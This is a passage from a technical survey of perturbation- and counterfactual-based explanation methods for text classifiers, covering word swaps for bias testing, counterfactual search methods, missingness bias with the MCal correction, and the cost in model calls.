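In *Transparent Neighborhood Approximation for Text Classifier Explanation by Probability-Based Editing*, Cai, Ntoutsi and colleagues (2024) object more broadly that using a neural generator means "explaining one black box with another", and the generator may well be the more complicated of the two. They criticise older methods such as XSPELLS and XPROAX, which use a network to convert a text into a list of numbers, change the numbers, and convert them back to get similar texts. Nobody can predict how a particular change to the numbers will affect the wording.

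Their alternative, XPROB, replaces the generator with word counts. It starts from real reviews that resemble the original but have the opposite label, and inserts the original's words into them one at a time. For each word, it looks for a position where the neighbouring words often appear beside it in a large collection of reviews. Anyone can look up the counts behind an edit. Cai's team report that the explanations are more stable than those from neural generators.

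XPROB starts from reviews in an unlabelled collection, so it doesn't depend on how a generator would write a negative review. The opposite label presumably comes from the classifier itself. But the starting reviews contain many words that weren't in the original, so several things still change at once, as in LLiMe's paraphrases. To account for this, XPROB gives the outside words their own scores.

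### When the generator refuses

A generator can also fail to write the texts. In the tests by Mihaila and colleagues, LLiMe failed to produce a valid explanation for 86% of the hateful posts and 4% of the grammar examples, but it produced one for every film review. They think safety filters probably caused the failures on hateful posts by blocking toxic paraphrases.

That explanation is plausible but incomplete. LIME-LLM's neutral texts also have to preserve the "hateful" or "offensive" label, and its generator has to copy any slur that the mask leaves in place. Yet LIME-LLM had the highest ROC-AUC of the five methods on these posts. Filling a few gaps in an existing post may be less likely to trigger a refusal than writing a new hateful one.

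LLiMe's ROC-AUC of 0.480 on these posts is almost meaningless because of the failures. The average either covers only the 7 posts with valid explanations, or includes the failures and mostly reflects how missing explanations were scored.

These failures would be concentrated in the posts whose removal a moderation team most needs to justify. Toned-down replacements would be harder to notice than an outright refusal, because the linear model would still return a score for every word.

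## Swapping in a chosen word or searching for an edit that flips the label

In a targeted swap, the investigator chooses the replacement word instead of leaving the choice to a language model, as input marginalization and the versions of LIME that generate replacements do. The investigator changes only that word and compares the classifier's outputs before and after. The result measures the effect of using one word instead of the other, not the importance of either word by itself.

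For "It is great fun", which has log-odds of 3 from the first invented classifier, three swaps for "great" give:

| New word | Text | Log-odds | Drop | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | It is good fun | 3 | 0 | positive |
| family | It is family fun | 1 | 2 | positive |
| no | It is no fun | −2 | 5 | negative |

Input marginalization gave "great" a single score of 1.41, which obscures the different effects of replacing it with "good" and with "no". The 5-point drop from replacing it with "no" doesn't measure the importance of "great" either. The "family" row shows that 2 of those points come from losing "great" and the other 3 from adding "no".

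Swaps also work for predictable words. Changing "she" and "her" to "he" and "his" would expose the CV screener that input marginalization missed, but only if someone thought to test for it.

### Identity terms and celebrity names

Researchers have mostly used swaps to look for bias. Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, tested a classifier that estimates how likely a comment is to be toxic, meaning rude enough to drive people out of a discussion. It gave "Some people are gay" a probability of 0.98 and "Some people are straight" 0.02, a difference of 11.2 points in log-odds. They measured the problem on real comments as follows:

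1. Make a list of identity terms, such as "gay", "straight" and "Muslim".
2. Take a comment x that contains one of them and swap in another term from the list wherever it occurs.
3. Run the classifier on both versions and note the absolute difference.
4. Repeat for every other term and average the differences.

As a formula, with x′ standing for the swapped versions:

gap(x) = average over x′ of | f(x) − f(x′) |

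They call the average over all comments the counterfactual token fairness gap. For non-toxic comments of at most ten tokens, it was 0.140.

Because the gap uses absolute differences, it doesn't show which groups get higher scores. A gap of 0 also doesn't make a classifier good. Garg's team trained another version that replaced every identity term with the same symbol, so the gap for those terms had to be 0. That version gave both of the sentences above a toxicity of 0.61. Every version they trained had an overall ROC-AUC between 0.962 and 0.964, so ordinary accuracy testing would not have revealed the problem.

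Prabhakaran, Hutchinson and Mitchell (2019), in *Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis to Detect Unintended Model Biases*, kept the sign. They replaced a pronoun in each of 4,000 online comments with the names of controversial celebrities, and averaged the change in the score for each name. Some names raised the toxicity score by over 0.03 on average, and others lowered it by almost 0.02. Those are small shifts, but within a single comment the highest and lowest scores differed by 0.10 to 0.12 on average. "I hate Justin Timberlake" got 0.90 and "I hate Rihanna" got 0.69. (This range can only grow as the list of names gets longer, so tests with different lists aren't comparable.)

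They also compared the set of comments labelled toxic before and after each swap, using the Jaccard distance, which is 1 minus the size of the overlap divided by the size of the two sets combined. The distance was between 0.10 and 0.40, depending on the threshold for "toxic". Prabhakaran and colleagues take this to mean that roughly 10–40% of the toxic labels could flip. That estimate may be a bit high, because the distance also counts comments that become toxic. If 10 of 100 toxic comments drop out and 10 others come in, the distance is 1 − 90/110 = 0.18.

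### Swaps that should change the answer

These tests assume that the right answer stays the same when a word is swapped, which isn't always true. Prabhakaran's team point out that "he is like Hitler" and "he is like Gandhi" should get different scores. Garg's team give the example of "That's so gay" and "That's so straight", since people use only the first as an insult.

Garg's team called such pairs asymmetric counterfactuals and concentrated on non-toxic comments, where they expected fewer of them. Some remain, since swapping one word turns "black power" into "white power". Ignoring these pairs can make a classifier miss toxic comments. When the team trained a classifier to give the same output whatever the identity term, it missed 83 toxic comments that the original had caught, and caught only 20 that the original had missed. One of the researchers judged that 27 of the 83 had an asymmetric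 counterfactual.

A swap can also produce unnatural text. Replacing "Christians" with "Jews" in "Christians go to church" gives an odd sentence unless "church" changes too, and replacing "straight" with "gay" turns "go straight home" into nonsense. The classifier's output may then change because of the odd combination, which is a milder form of the problem with deletion. Garg's team used only short comments, partly because swaps in them are more likely to make sense.

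### Language models as moderators

Auditors often compare a classifier's error rates for different groups instead. *Lost in Moderation* (2025) did this for five commercial moderation services. The services were most accurate on texts about women. On one dataset, Google's service flagged 385 of 400 texts about Jewish people, though only half of the 400 were toxic. But each group's error rate is measured on different texts, so the rates alone can't show that mentioning the group caused the errors.

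In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) filled each of 421 sentence templates from HateCheck, a test suite for hate-speech classifiers, with seven different groups in turn. They had four language models label the results in September 2026. All four had a balanced accuracy above 0.95 on the full suite, but the label depended on the group in 10.5% of the hateful templates for Hy4 Preview, 6.2% for DeepSeek Flash, 2.2% for GLM-5.3-Flash and 0.9% for MiniMax M3.1 Flash.

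Most of the errors were on statements about women. Hy4 missed 32 of the 325 hateful statements about women, or 9.8%, compared with an average of about 1.5% for the same statements about the other six groups. DeepSeek's miss rate was 4.4 percentage points higher for women than the average for the other groups. Hy4 missed, for example, "Women are just so sickening."

The models also generated explanations for their labels. In 22 of 30 templates that Hy4 got wrong for women, it described the statement as personal dislike or as not targeting a group, but cited protected status for another group in the same sentence. These explanations are weaker evidence than the labels because a model's stated reason may not be what produced its label. Wang and Song also added HateCheck's definition of hate speech to the prompt. The definition lists sex as a protected characteristic, but the gap for women remained.

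The models seemed to flag harmless texts more often for some groups, but most of this difference disappeared when the test used the same templates for every group. That part of the difference came from reclaimed slurs, which HateCheck includes only for some groups.

Wang and Song's test needs only labels, so the coarse confidences that ruined leave-one-out on ChatGPT don't affect it. But it can't detect a change too small to flip a label. It also depends on each template being equally hateful for all seven groups, as judged in HateCheck. Someone who thinks "women like you" is more often a remark about one person would count some of the misses as asymmetric.

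### Searching for the smallest edit

If nobody has a particular word in mind, an algorithm can look for one. A counterfactual explanation is a text x′ that is as close as possible to the original x but gets a different label y′:

minimise d(x, x′) subject to label(x′) = y′

Here d is some measure of distance, such as the number of changed words.

The label of "It is great fun" changes when the log-odds fall below 0. No single deletion flips it, since the lowest log-odds after a deletion are 1. Replacing "great" with "no" lowers the log-odds to −2 and flips the label, but replacing "fun" with "no" also flips it. The second edit gives "It is great no", which is as close to the original as "It is no fun" but isn't English, so a search also needs some preference for natural text.

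CLOSS, a method from 2021, gets this preference from BERT. McAleese and Keane (2024), in *A Comparative Analysis of Counterfactual Explanation Methods for Text Classifiers*, tested a simplified version that works like this:

1. BERT suggests 30 plausible replacements for each position.
2. The classifier's gradients give a quick estimate of how far each replacement would push the output towards the other label.
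3. Estimated Shapley values refine this by measuring what each replacement adds when others are already in place.
4. A beam search combines replacements, keeping only the 15 most promising texts at each step. It stops when the label changes or when 30% of the tokens are different.

This is a white-box method, because step 2 needs access to the classifier's internals. Harbecke and Alt's objection to gradients matters less here because the gradients only help to select replacements, and the classifier then labels the finished text. A bad gradient estimate can make the search miss an edit that flips the label, but it can't make the search report a flip that didn't happen.

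Other methods let a language model do the editing. For RELITC, Betti, Abrate and colleagues (2023), in *Relevance-based Infilling for Natural Language Counterfactuals*, first train BERT to restore the words that mattered most to the classifier, with the classifier's label written in front of the text. To edit a positive review, RELITC then takes these steps:

1. Rank the words by importance, using Integrated Gradients or SHAP, and hide the top 25%.
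2. Write "negative:" in front of the text.
3. Let BERT fill the gaps one at a time, starting with the one it is most certain about.
4. Produce 15 versions this way and run the classifier on each.
5. If any version gets the new label, hide fewer words and try again. If none does, hide more. Stop after four rounds at most.

On Yelp reviews, RELITC found an edit that flipped the label for 94% of the texts, against more than 99% for an older editor called MiCE. But it made only about half as many edits, 0.124 per word against 0.239. These averages leave out failed searches, which makes RELITC look slightly better, though a 6% failure rate is too low to explain such a large difference.

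Success can also depend on the direction of the flip. When Betti and colleagues tested RELITC on tweets, it flipped sexist tweets to non-sexist 97% of the time, but non-sexist tweets to sexist only 75% of the time. They suspect the editor had too few sexist examples to learn from, since only 15% of the tweets were sexist. A search may therefore fail because of the editor's limits rather than the classifier's high confidence.

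### How often the searches succeed

McAleese and Keane compared five methods on a BERT classifier, using 1,000 film-review sentences (SST-2) and 1,000 pairs from QNLI, where the classifier decides whether a sentence answers a question. Like CLOSS, HotFlip uses gradients to search for edits, and it can use any token, however implausible. Polyjuice is a version of GPT-2 trained to make general edits such as negation. FIZLE prompts GPT-4-Turbo for a counterfactual, and its guided version first prompts it to identify the important words.

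They measured the share of edits that flipped the label, the similarity to the original (1 means identical), and the perplexity, which is lower for text that GPT-2 finds more natural:

| Measure | HotFlip | CLOSS | Polyjuice | FIZLE, naive | FIZLE, guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews: labels flipped | 63% | 96% | 35% | 88% | 85% |
| Film reviews: similarity | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
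| Film reviews: perplexity | 653 | 489 | 139 | 277 | 312 |
| Question and answer: labels flipped | 88% | 99% | 39% | 42% | 26% |
| Question and answer: similarity | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Question and answer: perplexity | 132 | 102 | 80 | 69 | 80 |

The flip rate is the most important measure in this table, because an unedited text would have perfect similarity and natural wording but explain nothing. CLOSS clearly has the best flip rate. GPT-4 did nearly as well on film reviews, probably because the words a sentiment classifier relies on are easy to guess. Its guesses mostly failed on the question task.

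McAleese and Keane conclude that some tasks require access to the gradients, but *Expliquer une boîte noire sans boîte noire*, by Delaunay, Galárraga and Largouët, suggests that repeatedly trying replacements might be enough. Their method, Growing Net, uses no gradients. It replaces one random word with a related word from WordNet, a dictionary of word relations, and runs the classifier. If many such attempts fail to change the label, it replaces two words at a time, then three, until the label changes.

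They compared "transparent" methods, which change words directly, with "opaque" ones like xSPELLS, which alter a numerical version of the text. These are the flip rates for a DistilBERT classifier, with 100 texts per task:

| Method | Type | Fake headlines | Spam | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEDC (masks words) | transparent | 1.00 | 0.56 | 0.98 |
| Growing Net | transparent | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
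| Growing Language | transparent | 0.77 | 0.17 | 0.92 |
| Polyjuice | partly opaque | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.29 |
| xSPELLS | opaque | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| CounterfactualGAN | opaque | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.48 |

The opaque xSPELLS had the highest flip rate on spam, so flip rates alone don't show that opaque methods are worse. The text these methods produce is a better argument against them. From "This is one of Polanski's best films", CounterfactualGAN produced "this is one of shot kingdom intelligence's all", while Growing Language just changed "best" to "worst". Delaunay and colleagues have a stake in the comparison because they designed both Growing methods, but this example is still persuasive.

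### When the edit is only a trick

An adversarial example is also a slightly altered text that gets a different label, but the attacker wants the classifier to be wrong without readers noticing the change. A counterfactual explanation should contain a change that readers notice and understand.

The definition of a counterfactual explanation doesn't require this difference. "It is grat fum" contains neither "great" nor "fun", so the first invented classifier gives it log-odds of −1 and labels it negative, though a reader would still take it as praise. If distance is the number of changed letters, the search would return this misspelled text, which is 2 away from the original, rather than "It is no fun", which is 5 away.

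The misspelling shows that the classifier depends on exact spelling. Someone fighting spammers would want to know that, but it doesn't help a person who asks why the correctly spelled review came out positive.

A flip is a fault only if the true label stayed the same, and the classifier's output can't show whether it did. "It is no fun" flips the label because the opinion has reversed, so the classifier is right both times. A search for flips also misses the opposite fault, where the label should change but doesn't. In Betti's data, people had rewritten short Yelp reviews to reverse their sentiment, but the classifier changed its label for only 77% of the rewritten versions.

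### What one flip leaves out

A flip shows that one particular text lies across the decision boundary, but not how many other words would also have changed the label. *Interpreting Text Classifiers by Learning Context-sensitive Influence of Words* (Kumar, Dixit and Shah, 2021) presents MOXIE, a method that estimates an "unlike ratio", the share of words of the same part of speech that would change the label if they replaced the original. Running the classifier on every candidate would take too long, so MOXIE trains a second network to predict the results.

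The ratio distinguishes flips that depend on the inserted word from flips that depend on the removed one. In "It is great fun", only replacing "great" with "no" changes the label, so the ratio for "great" is close to 0 and the flip depends on "no". The second invented classifier counts only "great" and "superb" as positive, so replacing "great" in "A great film" with almost any other word makes the label negative, and the ratio is close to 1. Someone who saw only "great → no" and "great → dull" couldn't tell these cases apart.

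A flip also doesn't show whether the new word is likely, since a search returns any word that flips the label. Even a trivial edit can flip the label if the classifier's score is already close to the decision boundary. If a review has log-odds of 0.1, changing a comma might flip it, and that change would be a correct but useless counterfactual explanation.

### Several edits at once

Many searches change more than one word. Bhan, Chesneau and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing textual counterfactual explanation intelligibility through Counterfactual Feature Importance*, show a film review that needed nine replacements to go from negative to positive. Some replacements, such as "sucked" to "deserves", were obviously relevant, but others, such as "oh" to "no", weren't. The researchers therefore score each edit separately, using one of two methods.

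One way to score the edits uses the search itself. TIGTEC replaces words one at a time to reduce a cost that combines the probability of the target label with the distance in meaning from the original text. Each edit's score is how much it lowered the cost. In the review, replacing "crap" with "world" scored highest, and only three of the nine edits mattered much. The other way applies Integrated Gradients to the path from the original text to the edited one.

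The two often rank edits differently. The rank correlation between them was 0.26 for film reviews and 0.42 for classifying films as horror or comedy. In one example with nine edits, only four had the same rank in both.

Both have weaknesses that could explain this. The gradient version passes through mixtures of two words that correspond to no text. The search version depends on the order of the edits. Suppose a search turns "A great, superb film" into "A dull, long film" for the second invented classifier:

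| Step | Text | Log-odds | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | A great, superb film | 3 | – |
| great → dull | A dull, superb film | 3 | 0 |
| superb → long | A dull, long film | −2 | 5 |

The second edit gets all the credit, but the first would have got it if the search had started with "superb". Averaging over both orders gives each edit 2.5 points, which is again its Shapley value. Undoing an edit in the finished text and running the classifier once more shows whether that edit was necessary. Here, undoing either edit brings the log-odds back to 3, so both are necessary for the flip. In the nine-edit review, the same check would show whether "oh" had to change.

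## Testing for errors caused by unnatural inputs and correcting them

Deleting a word can make a sentence ungrammatical as well as remove information, and the attribution score assigns the whole resulting change in the classifier's output to that word. This is why leave-one-out gave "It" a point in "It is great fun".

Deleting some words damages a sentence more than deleting others. "It is great fun today" becomes ungrammatical without "is" but not without "today". This uneven damage raises the scores of grammatically necessary words relative to the rest, which can change the order of the words. If every deletion did the same damage, all the scores would rise by the same amount and the order would stay the same.

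### Confident answers to nonsense

*Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* (Feng, Wallace and colleagues, 2018) reported early evidence of this problem. It used input reduction, which repeatedly deletes the least important word from a text as long as the label stays the same. The remaining words often made no sense to people, although they should have been the ones that mattered most, and the classifiers still gave the original label with high confidence.

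A nonsensical remainder can accurately reflect a classifier's rule. For the classifier in an earlier example, which labels any review mentioning "Friday" as positive, input reduction would shorten "A great film for Friday" to "Friday", with the log-odds still at 2, because that word is enough for a positive label. But a classifier may also be confident about a fragment because its training never included fragments, and input reduction doesn't distinguish between these two cases.

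Feng and colleagues link their results to poor confidence calibration, meaning that a model's probabilities don't match how often it is right. They trained their models further to spread probability more evenly over the labels (high-entropy outputs) when given the reduced texts. This made the models easier to interpret with input reduction and didn't lower their accuracy on ordinary texts.

### How much accuracy each alteration costs

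Pham and colleagues measured how many percentage points of accuracy three BERT classifiers lost when the texts were altered:

| | Film reviews | Sentence pairs | Reading comprehension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the original texts | 87.83 | 90.92 | 69.10 |
| Loss from deleting one token | 3.52 | 4.92 | 1.10 |
| Loss from replacing one token using BERT | 2.20 | 4.86 | 0.24 |
| Loss on LIME's samples | 16.38 | 25.74 | 17.85 |

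They conclude that a single deletion does too little harm to justify the trouble of realistic replacements. LIME's samples do more harm. On reading comprehension, a task with two labels, they reduce the classifier's accuracy to 51%, about the same as random guessing.

Missing information could explain a good part of LIME's 16-point loss on film reviews. When Pham's team deleted a random 30% of the words and trained new classifiers on the damaged texts, accuracy still fell by 7 points, and LIME deletes even more words.

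The comparison between deletion and replacement is also less clear than it looks, because BERT's best guess is the original word in about half to two thirds of cases. If the replaced texts include those left unchanged, accuracy on the texts that did change fell by about 4 points for film reviews and 12 for sentence pairs, which is more than the drop from deletion. A fluent replacement can change what a text means, which lowers accuracy even if the new text is natural.

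A bigger problem is that accuracy changes only when a label flips, whereas attribution scores depend on probabilities. If deleting a comma lowers a probability from 0.98 to 0.60, the label stays the same but the comma scores 5 points in log-odds. An accuracy test would also miss the scores of "It" and "is" in "It is great fun", since deleting either word leaves the label unchanged. The small losses in the table therefore don't show that leave-one-out scores are accurate.

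### Scores that depend on the random seed

Many researchers object to unnatural inputs because such inputs make it hard to tell whether the output changed due to missing information or unfamiliar text. Hase and colleagues think the stronger objection is that a classifier's outputs for these inputs depend heavily on its prior and random seed, because it can't learn from its training data how to treat inputs that never appear there. The prior includes the assumptions and settings the classifier's designers chose before training, and the seed determines the initial weights and the order of the training examples. In the "decent" example, this dependence made a word's score change sign between two copies of a classifier, which treated the mask token differently.

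They call the resulting explanations "socially misaligned", a term from Jacovi and Goldberg for explanations that convey a different kind of information from what people expect. Here, people expect to see what the classifier learned from its data. The same objection applies to tests that evaluate an explanation by deleting its highest-ranked words.

The argument is convincing for a mask token that never appeared in training on the task. It is weaker for a text like "is great fun", because people write clipped reviews and the training data may include some. Its practical importance depends on how much the scores vary between seeds compared with the outputs for ordinary texts. Hase's team trained ten copies of each classifier with different seeds but used them to measure accuracy on altered texts, which is only indirect evidence.

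### Five ways to remove the same words

For that experiment, they removed a random 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens from film reviews and sentence pairs, using five methods. Each method removes the same amount of the original text, so a difference in accuracy should come from the method. The classifiers were versions of BERT and RoBERTa.

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Attention mask | One of the two best |
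| Mask token | One of the two best |
| Deletion, closing the gap | Up to 4.72 points below the attention mask (RoBERTa, film reviews) |
| Zero vector | Up to 10.45 points below the mask token (BERT, film reviews) |
| Replacement using a language model | Regularly more than 10 points below the best |

On sentence pairs, the better of the top two methods beat the third-best by up to 1.61 points for BERT and 5.48 for RoBERTa. On film reviews, the largest margins were 2.42 and 4.72 points. The choice of method therefore matters, but at a 20% or 50% deletion rate it may matter less than these maximums suggest.

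Language-model replacement did surprisingly poorly for a method meant to avoid unnatural text, but the comparison wasn't fair. For the other four methods, the team altered each text in ten ways and took the majority label. Replacement was so slow that they altered each text only once. If ten independent guesses are each right 70% of the time, their majority is right about 90% of the time, with ties settled by a coin toss. Guesses about the same text aren't independent, so the real advantage is smaller, but it could still explain part of the gap.

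Accuracy is also a poor measure of how natural a replacement is. A blank in "It is … fun" adds nothing about the film, but a language model may fill it with "no". The classifier would then be right to change its label, but the experiment would count the change as an error. These results support using the attention mask or the mask token instead of zeros, but they don't show that texts filled in by a language model are less natural than texts with gaps.

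### Training on altered texts

To correct these errors, Hase and colleagues prefer Counterfactual Training, which trains the classifier on altered texts as well as the originals. For every text in a training batch, they add a copy that keeps a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the tokens and has the same label as the original.

For BERT on sentence pairs, it raised accuracy on altered texts by up to 22.9 points and nearly eliminated the differences between the four removal methods they tried. (They left out language-model replacement because it would have taken too long.) Accuracy on ordinary texts fell by only 0.7 points on average across six datasets. The largest drop was 1.5 points, on a dataset about medical evidence, and accuracy on one fact-checking dataset didn't fall.

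The team argues that a text can keep its original label after words are deleted, even if only "It is" remains of a positive review. The classifier sees many such texts with different labels, so it should learn a probability that fits the remaining words. Ideally, its output for "It is … fun" would be the share of reviews with those words that are positive, whatever the missing word was.

This is close to what input marginalization computes with BERT, except that the classifier now makes the inference itself. A predictable word could still score near 0, but that score would describe the classifier accurately, because the classifier would not need the word.

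The training also seems to reduce the problem that Feng's team found. On sentence pairs, Hase's team searched at random for small sets of words that would preserve an ordinary classifier's confidence. Given only the best sets, which contained at most half the words, the classifier was on average 1.5 percentage points more confident in its label than with the full text. After training on altered texts, it was 15.4 points less confident when given the best sets from the same search. Hase's team argue that the first classifier's apparent simplicity comes from its accidental behaviour on unfamiliar input, so it would be a mistake to consider it easier to explain because a few words seem to account for its decision.

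Counterfactual Training has two practical limits. Its altered copies lose at least half their tokens, so they resemble LIME's samples much more than texts with one word missing. It also produces a new classifier, which has to be the one in use, because the method can't explain a decision that an older classifier has already made.

### Missingness bias

The out-of-distribution problem covers any unreliable response to an altered text. Missingness bias is a narrower problem, a systematic shift in a model's predictions when features are removed, whichever features they are. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) gives the example of a classifier that correctly reports a tumour in a brain scan but switches to "healthy" when irrelevant parts of the image are blacked out, although the tumour is still visible. With a deletion method, those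 irrelevant parts would appear to be evidence of a tumour.

Jain and colleagues introduced a measure of this shift for images in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022). They found that blacking out pixels pushed predictions towards unrelated classes, and that the resulting LIME explanations were indistinguishable from random ones. The measure is the KL divergence between the label frequencies on altered and clean inputs:

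bias = Σ_y q(y) · log( q(y) / p(y) )

Here p(y) is the share of clean texts that the classifier gives label y, and q(y) is the share of altered texts. Suppose it labels 50 of 100 reviews positive, but only 20 after someone deletes half the words in each. With base-2 logarithms, the bias is

0.2 · log₂(0.2 / 0.5) + 0.8 · log₂(0.8 / 0.5) = −0.26 + 0.54 = 0.28

If the frequencies hadn't changed, the bias would be 0. If every altered review came out negative, it would be 1.

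The bias can be 0 even when there are errors. If the predictions for ten reviews switch from positive to negative and ten others switch the opposite way, the label frequencies stay the same. The bias can also be nonzero when there is no error. Suppose 60% of reviews are positive and someone deletes every word. The best possible classifier would give each blank text a 0.6 probability of being positive, so it would label them all positive, and the bias would be 0.74.

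Comparing average probabilities avoids this false alarm. In the example, the average probability of "positive" is still 0.6. If a classifier's probabilities are correct given whichever words remain, deleting random words doesn't change their average. A shift in the average is therefore better evidence of a problem than a shift in the label counts.

### A linear correction of the output

Sridhar's team also propose a cheap repair called MCal, which leaves the classifier alone and corrects its outputs. It uses the logits, the raw scores for each label that a classifier converts into probabilities:

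1. Run the classifier on a set of clean texts and record its labels.
2. Remove random words from the texts and record the logits z.
3. Fit a linear correction, R(z) = Wz + b, so that the corrected logits for each altered text predict the label of its clean version.
4. Run LIME or another deletion method on the corrected outputs.

For four labels, W is a table of 16 numbers and b is a list of 4. The correction needs no human labels, because it uses the classifier's own outputs on clean texts. The fitting problem is convex, so any solution that can't be improved by small changes is the best linear correction for the data. In one test, each fit took at most five seconds. The team recommends a separate correction for each deletion rate, since the bias tends to change as more words are deleted.

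A correction like this uses only the classifier's output, which doesn't show which deletions broke the grammar. Suppose that, for the first invented classifier, the correction adds 1 to the log-odds of every text with a missing word. Deleting "It" leaves the ungrammatical "is great fun", and the correction rightly brings the score of "It" to 0. But deleting "great" leaves "It is fun", which is grammatical and needed no correction. It gets the extra point anyway, so the score of "great" falls from 2 to 1.

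More generally, a linear correction of a two-label classifier's log-odds multiplies them by one number and adds another. If the multiplier is positive, leave-one-out's ranking of the words stays the same. Using separate corrections for different deletion rates doesn't change that ranking either, because every text in leave-one-out has one word missing. It can change LIME's ranking, because LIME's samples have different numbers of words missing. With three or more labels, the correction can also use the other labels' logits, so even leave-one-out's ranking may change.

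### MCal's results on medical questions

Sridhar and colleagues tested MCal for language on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight language model, using two sets of multiple-choice medical questions. They removed up to 90% of the words and averaged the missingness bias over the deletion rates:

| Method | MedQA | MedMCQA |
|---|---|---|
| None (words become "UNKWORDS") | 0.161 | 0.189 |
| "Replacement" | 0.150 | 0.259 |
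| Retraining on altered texts | 0.170 | 0.152 |
| Attention mask | 0.027 | 0.140 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.157 | 0.781 |
| Vector scaling | 0.095 | 0.113 |
| MCal | 0.0009 | 0.0090 |

If all four answers were equally common on clean texts, a model that chose one of them half the time would have a bias of 0.14, using natural logarithms. The uncorrected model's bias is slightly higher, and MCal removes nearly all of it.

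The "replacement" baseline is misleadingly named, because for text it deletes the words and closes the gap. It doesn't use a language model to fill in new words, so the results don't show how MCal compares with input marginalization or the filled version of LIME.

The table's bias figure for temperature scaling on MedMCQA looks wrong, because it is four times the uncorrected model's. Temperature scaling divides all the logits by the same positive number, which can't change which label comes first, so the two biases should match, as they nearly do on MedQA. This makes comparisons between the weaker methods on MedMCQA unreliable, though only a much larger error would eliminate MCal's lead.

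MCal does better than retraining in the table, but it uses a separate correction for each deletion rate, while the retrained model has to handle every rate. With a single correction for all rates, MCal typically did worse than retraining.

A low bias is also fairly easy to achieve, because adding the right constant to each label's logit can restore the original label frequencies even if the model is guessing. Sridhar's team checked for this problem and reports that the correction improved accuracy on altered inputs. That supports their view that missingness bias is often "a superficial artifact" of the outputs, but it doesn't show that the attribution scores are right.

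The direct evidence on explanations is more limited. The team measured improvements in LIME and SHAP only on brain scans. For text, they show selected examples with GPT-4o-mini. In a question about a drug's side effects, the correction raised the importance of "hematuria" (blood in the urine), a typical sign of poisoning by the drug cyclophosphamide, and lowered that of "suprapubic", which only describes a location. This seems medically sensible, but the team acknowledge that it still needs expert review and further tests of faithfulness.

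### Checking for the problem

Anyone who can run a classifier can test whether unnatural inputs are distorting explanations of its predictions. A few hundred texts from its normal use are enough for a first check.

1. **Compare the labels.** Alter the texts exactly as the explanation method does, with the same placeholder and the same share of words missing. Compare the label frequencies with those for the clean texts, and the average probabilities too. With 400 texts, a label's share is uncertain by about 5 percentage points, so small shifts mean little.
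2. **Score neutral words.** Pick some words that shouldn't matter and whose deletion leaves a grammatical sentence, and others whose deletion breaks it. In "It is great fun today", the first invented classifier gives "today" a leave-one-out score of 0 and "is" a score of 1. A consistent gap like this suggests that broken grammar is inflating the scores.
3. **Use a second placeholder.** Repeat the explanation with the mask token instead of deletion, for example, and see which scores change. The invented classifier's grammar rule ignores placeholders, so "It" would fall from 1 to 0 while "great" stayed at 2.
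4. **Measure how unlikely the altered texts are.** Run a language model on each text before and after the deletion, and record how much the average log-probability per token falls. If neutral words score higher when their deletion makes the text less likely, damage is the probable cause.

None of these checks is conclusive. A classifier may use a word that the investigator considers neutral, and two placeholders can cause the same error. The language model may also assign a low probability to a text that was common in the classifier's training data, or a high probability to one that was rare. It can't give a useful probability for a mask token, so the likelihood check works only for deletions and real replacement words. But if neutral words regularly score 1 point, a content word that scores 1 point shouldn't be part of the explanation.

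### Choosing a correction

The best correction depends mainly on what access the investigator has:

| Access to the classifier | Suitable correction |
|---|---|
| Can retrain it before use | Train it on altered texts |
| Can change its internals, but not retrain it | Hide words with the attention mask |
| Can submit texts and see every label's probability | Correct the outputs with MCal, or fill the gaps using a language model |
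| Can submit texts and see only the label | Compare complete sentences with targeted swaps |

MCal doesn't need access to the model's internals, because the logarithms of the probabilities can serve as logits. But for leave-one-out on a two-label classifier, filling the gap left by the removed word is the better choice if the ranking of words by importance matters, because a linear correction of the log-odds won't change that ranking.

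Filling gaps with BERT doesn't guarantee natural text. BERT was trained mainly on Wikipedia and books, which don't read much like film reviews. Pham and colleagues measured its loss when predicting hidden words in reviews (lower is better). Further training on reviews reduced the loss from 3.50 to 3.29. Assuming natural logarithms, these losses are equivalent to choosing among about 33 and 27 equally likely words.

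The fit could be much worse for clinical notes, legal contracts or slang. BERT might insert an ordinary word where the classifier's training texts would usually have a technical term, and the new text would be out-of-distribution again. The likelihood check can catch this, but it should use a different language model, preferably one trained on texts from the classifier's field, because the model that generated the replacements would assign them a high likelihood.

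## Counting model calls and choosing within a budget

For a 25-token sentence, leave-one-out needs 26 forward passes through the classifier, while input marginalization over BERT's whole vocabulary needs about 763,000. Some methods also call a language model to generate the replacements, and a method can need few calls to one model but many to the other.

Let n be the number of tokens, N the number of altered texts that LIME samples, and k the average number of candidates per token. If every word is one token, the counts are:

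- **Leave-one-out:** n + 1 classifier passes.
- **LIME:** N classifier passes, whatever the length of the text.
- **LIME with BERT filling:** N classifier passes, plus N BERT passes if BERT fills all the gaps in a text at once. Filling them one at a time takes a BERT pass for each gap, or about 13,000 for 1,000 copies of a 25-token sentence.
- **Input marginalization:** n × k classifier passes and n BERT passes. The original text needs no extra pass if the original word is among the candidates.
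- **LIME-LLM:** 20 classifier passes, plus one call to a large language model that writes all 20 texts.

(The pseudocode by Kim and colleagues runs BERT again for every candidate, but one pass per position already gives the probabilities of all 30,522 tokens.)

The table uses 1,000 LIME samples, as Pham and colleagues did, and the average numbers of candidates that Kim's team measured at two probability thresholds:

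| Method | Classifier passes, 25 tokens | Classifier passes, 300 tokens | Language-model calls, 25 / 300 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted swap | 2 | 2 | none |
| LIME-LLM | 20 | 20 | 1 / 1 (large model) |
| Leave-one-out | 26 | 301 | none |
| Replacement, 10 candidates | 250 | 3,000 | 25 / 300 |
| Replacement, threshold 0.001 (33 candidates) | 825 | 9,900 | 25 / 300 |
| LIME | 1,000 | 1,000 | none |
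| LIME with BERT filling | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 / 1,000 |
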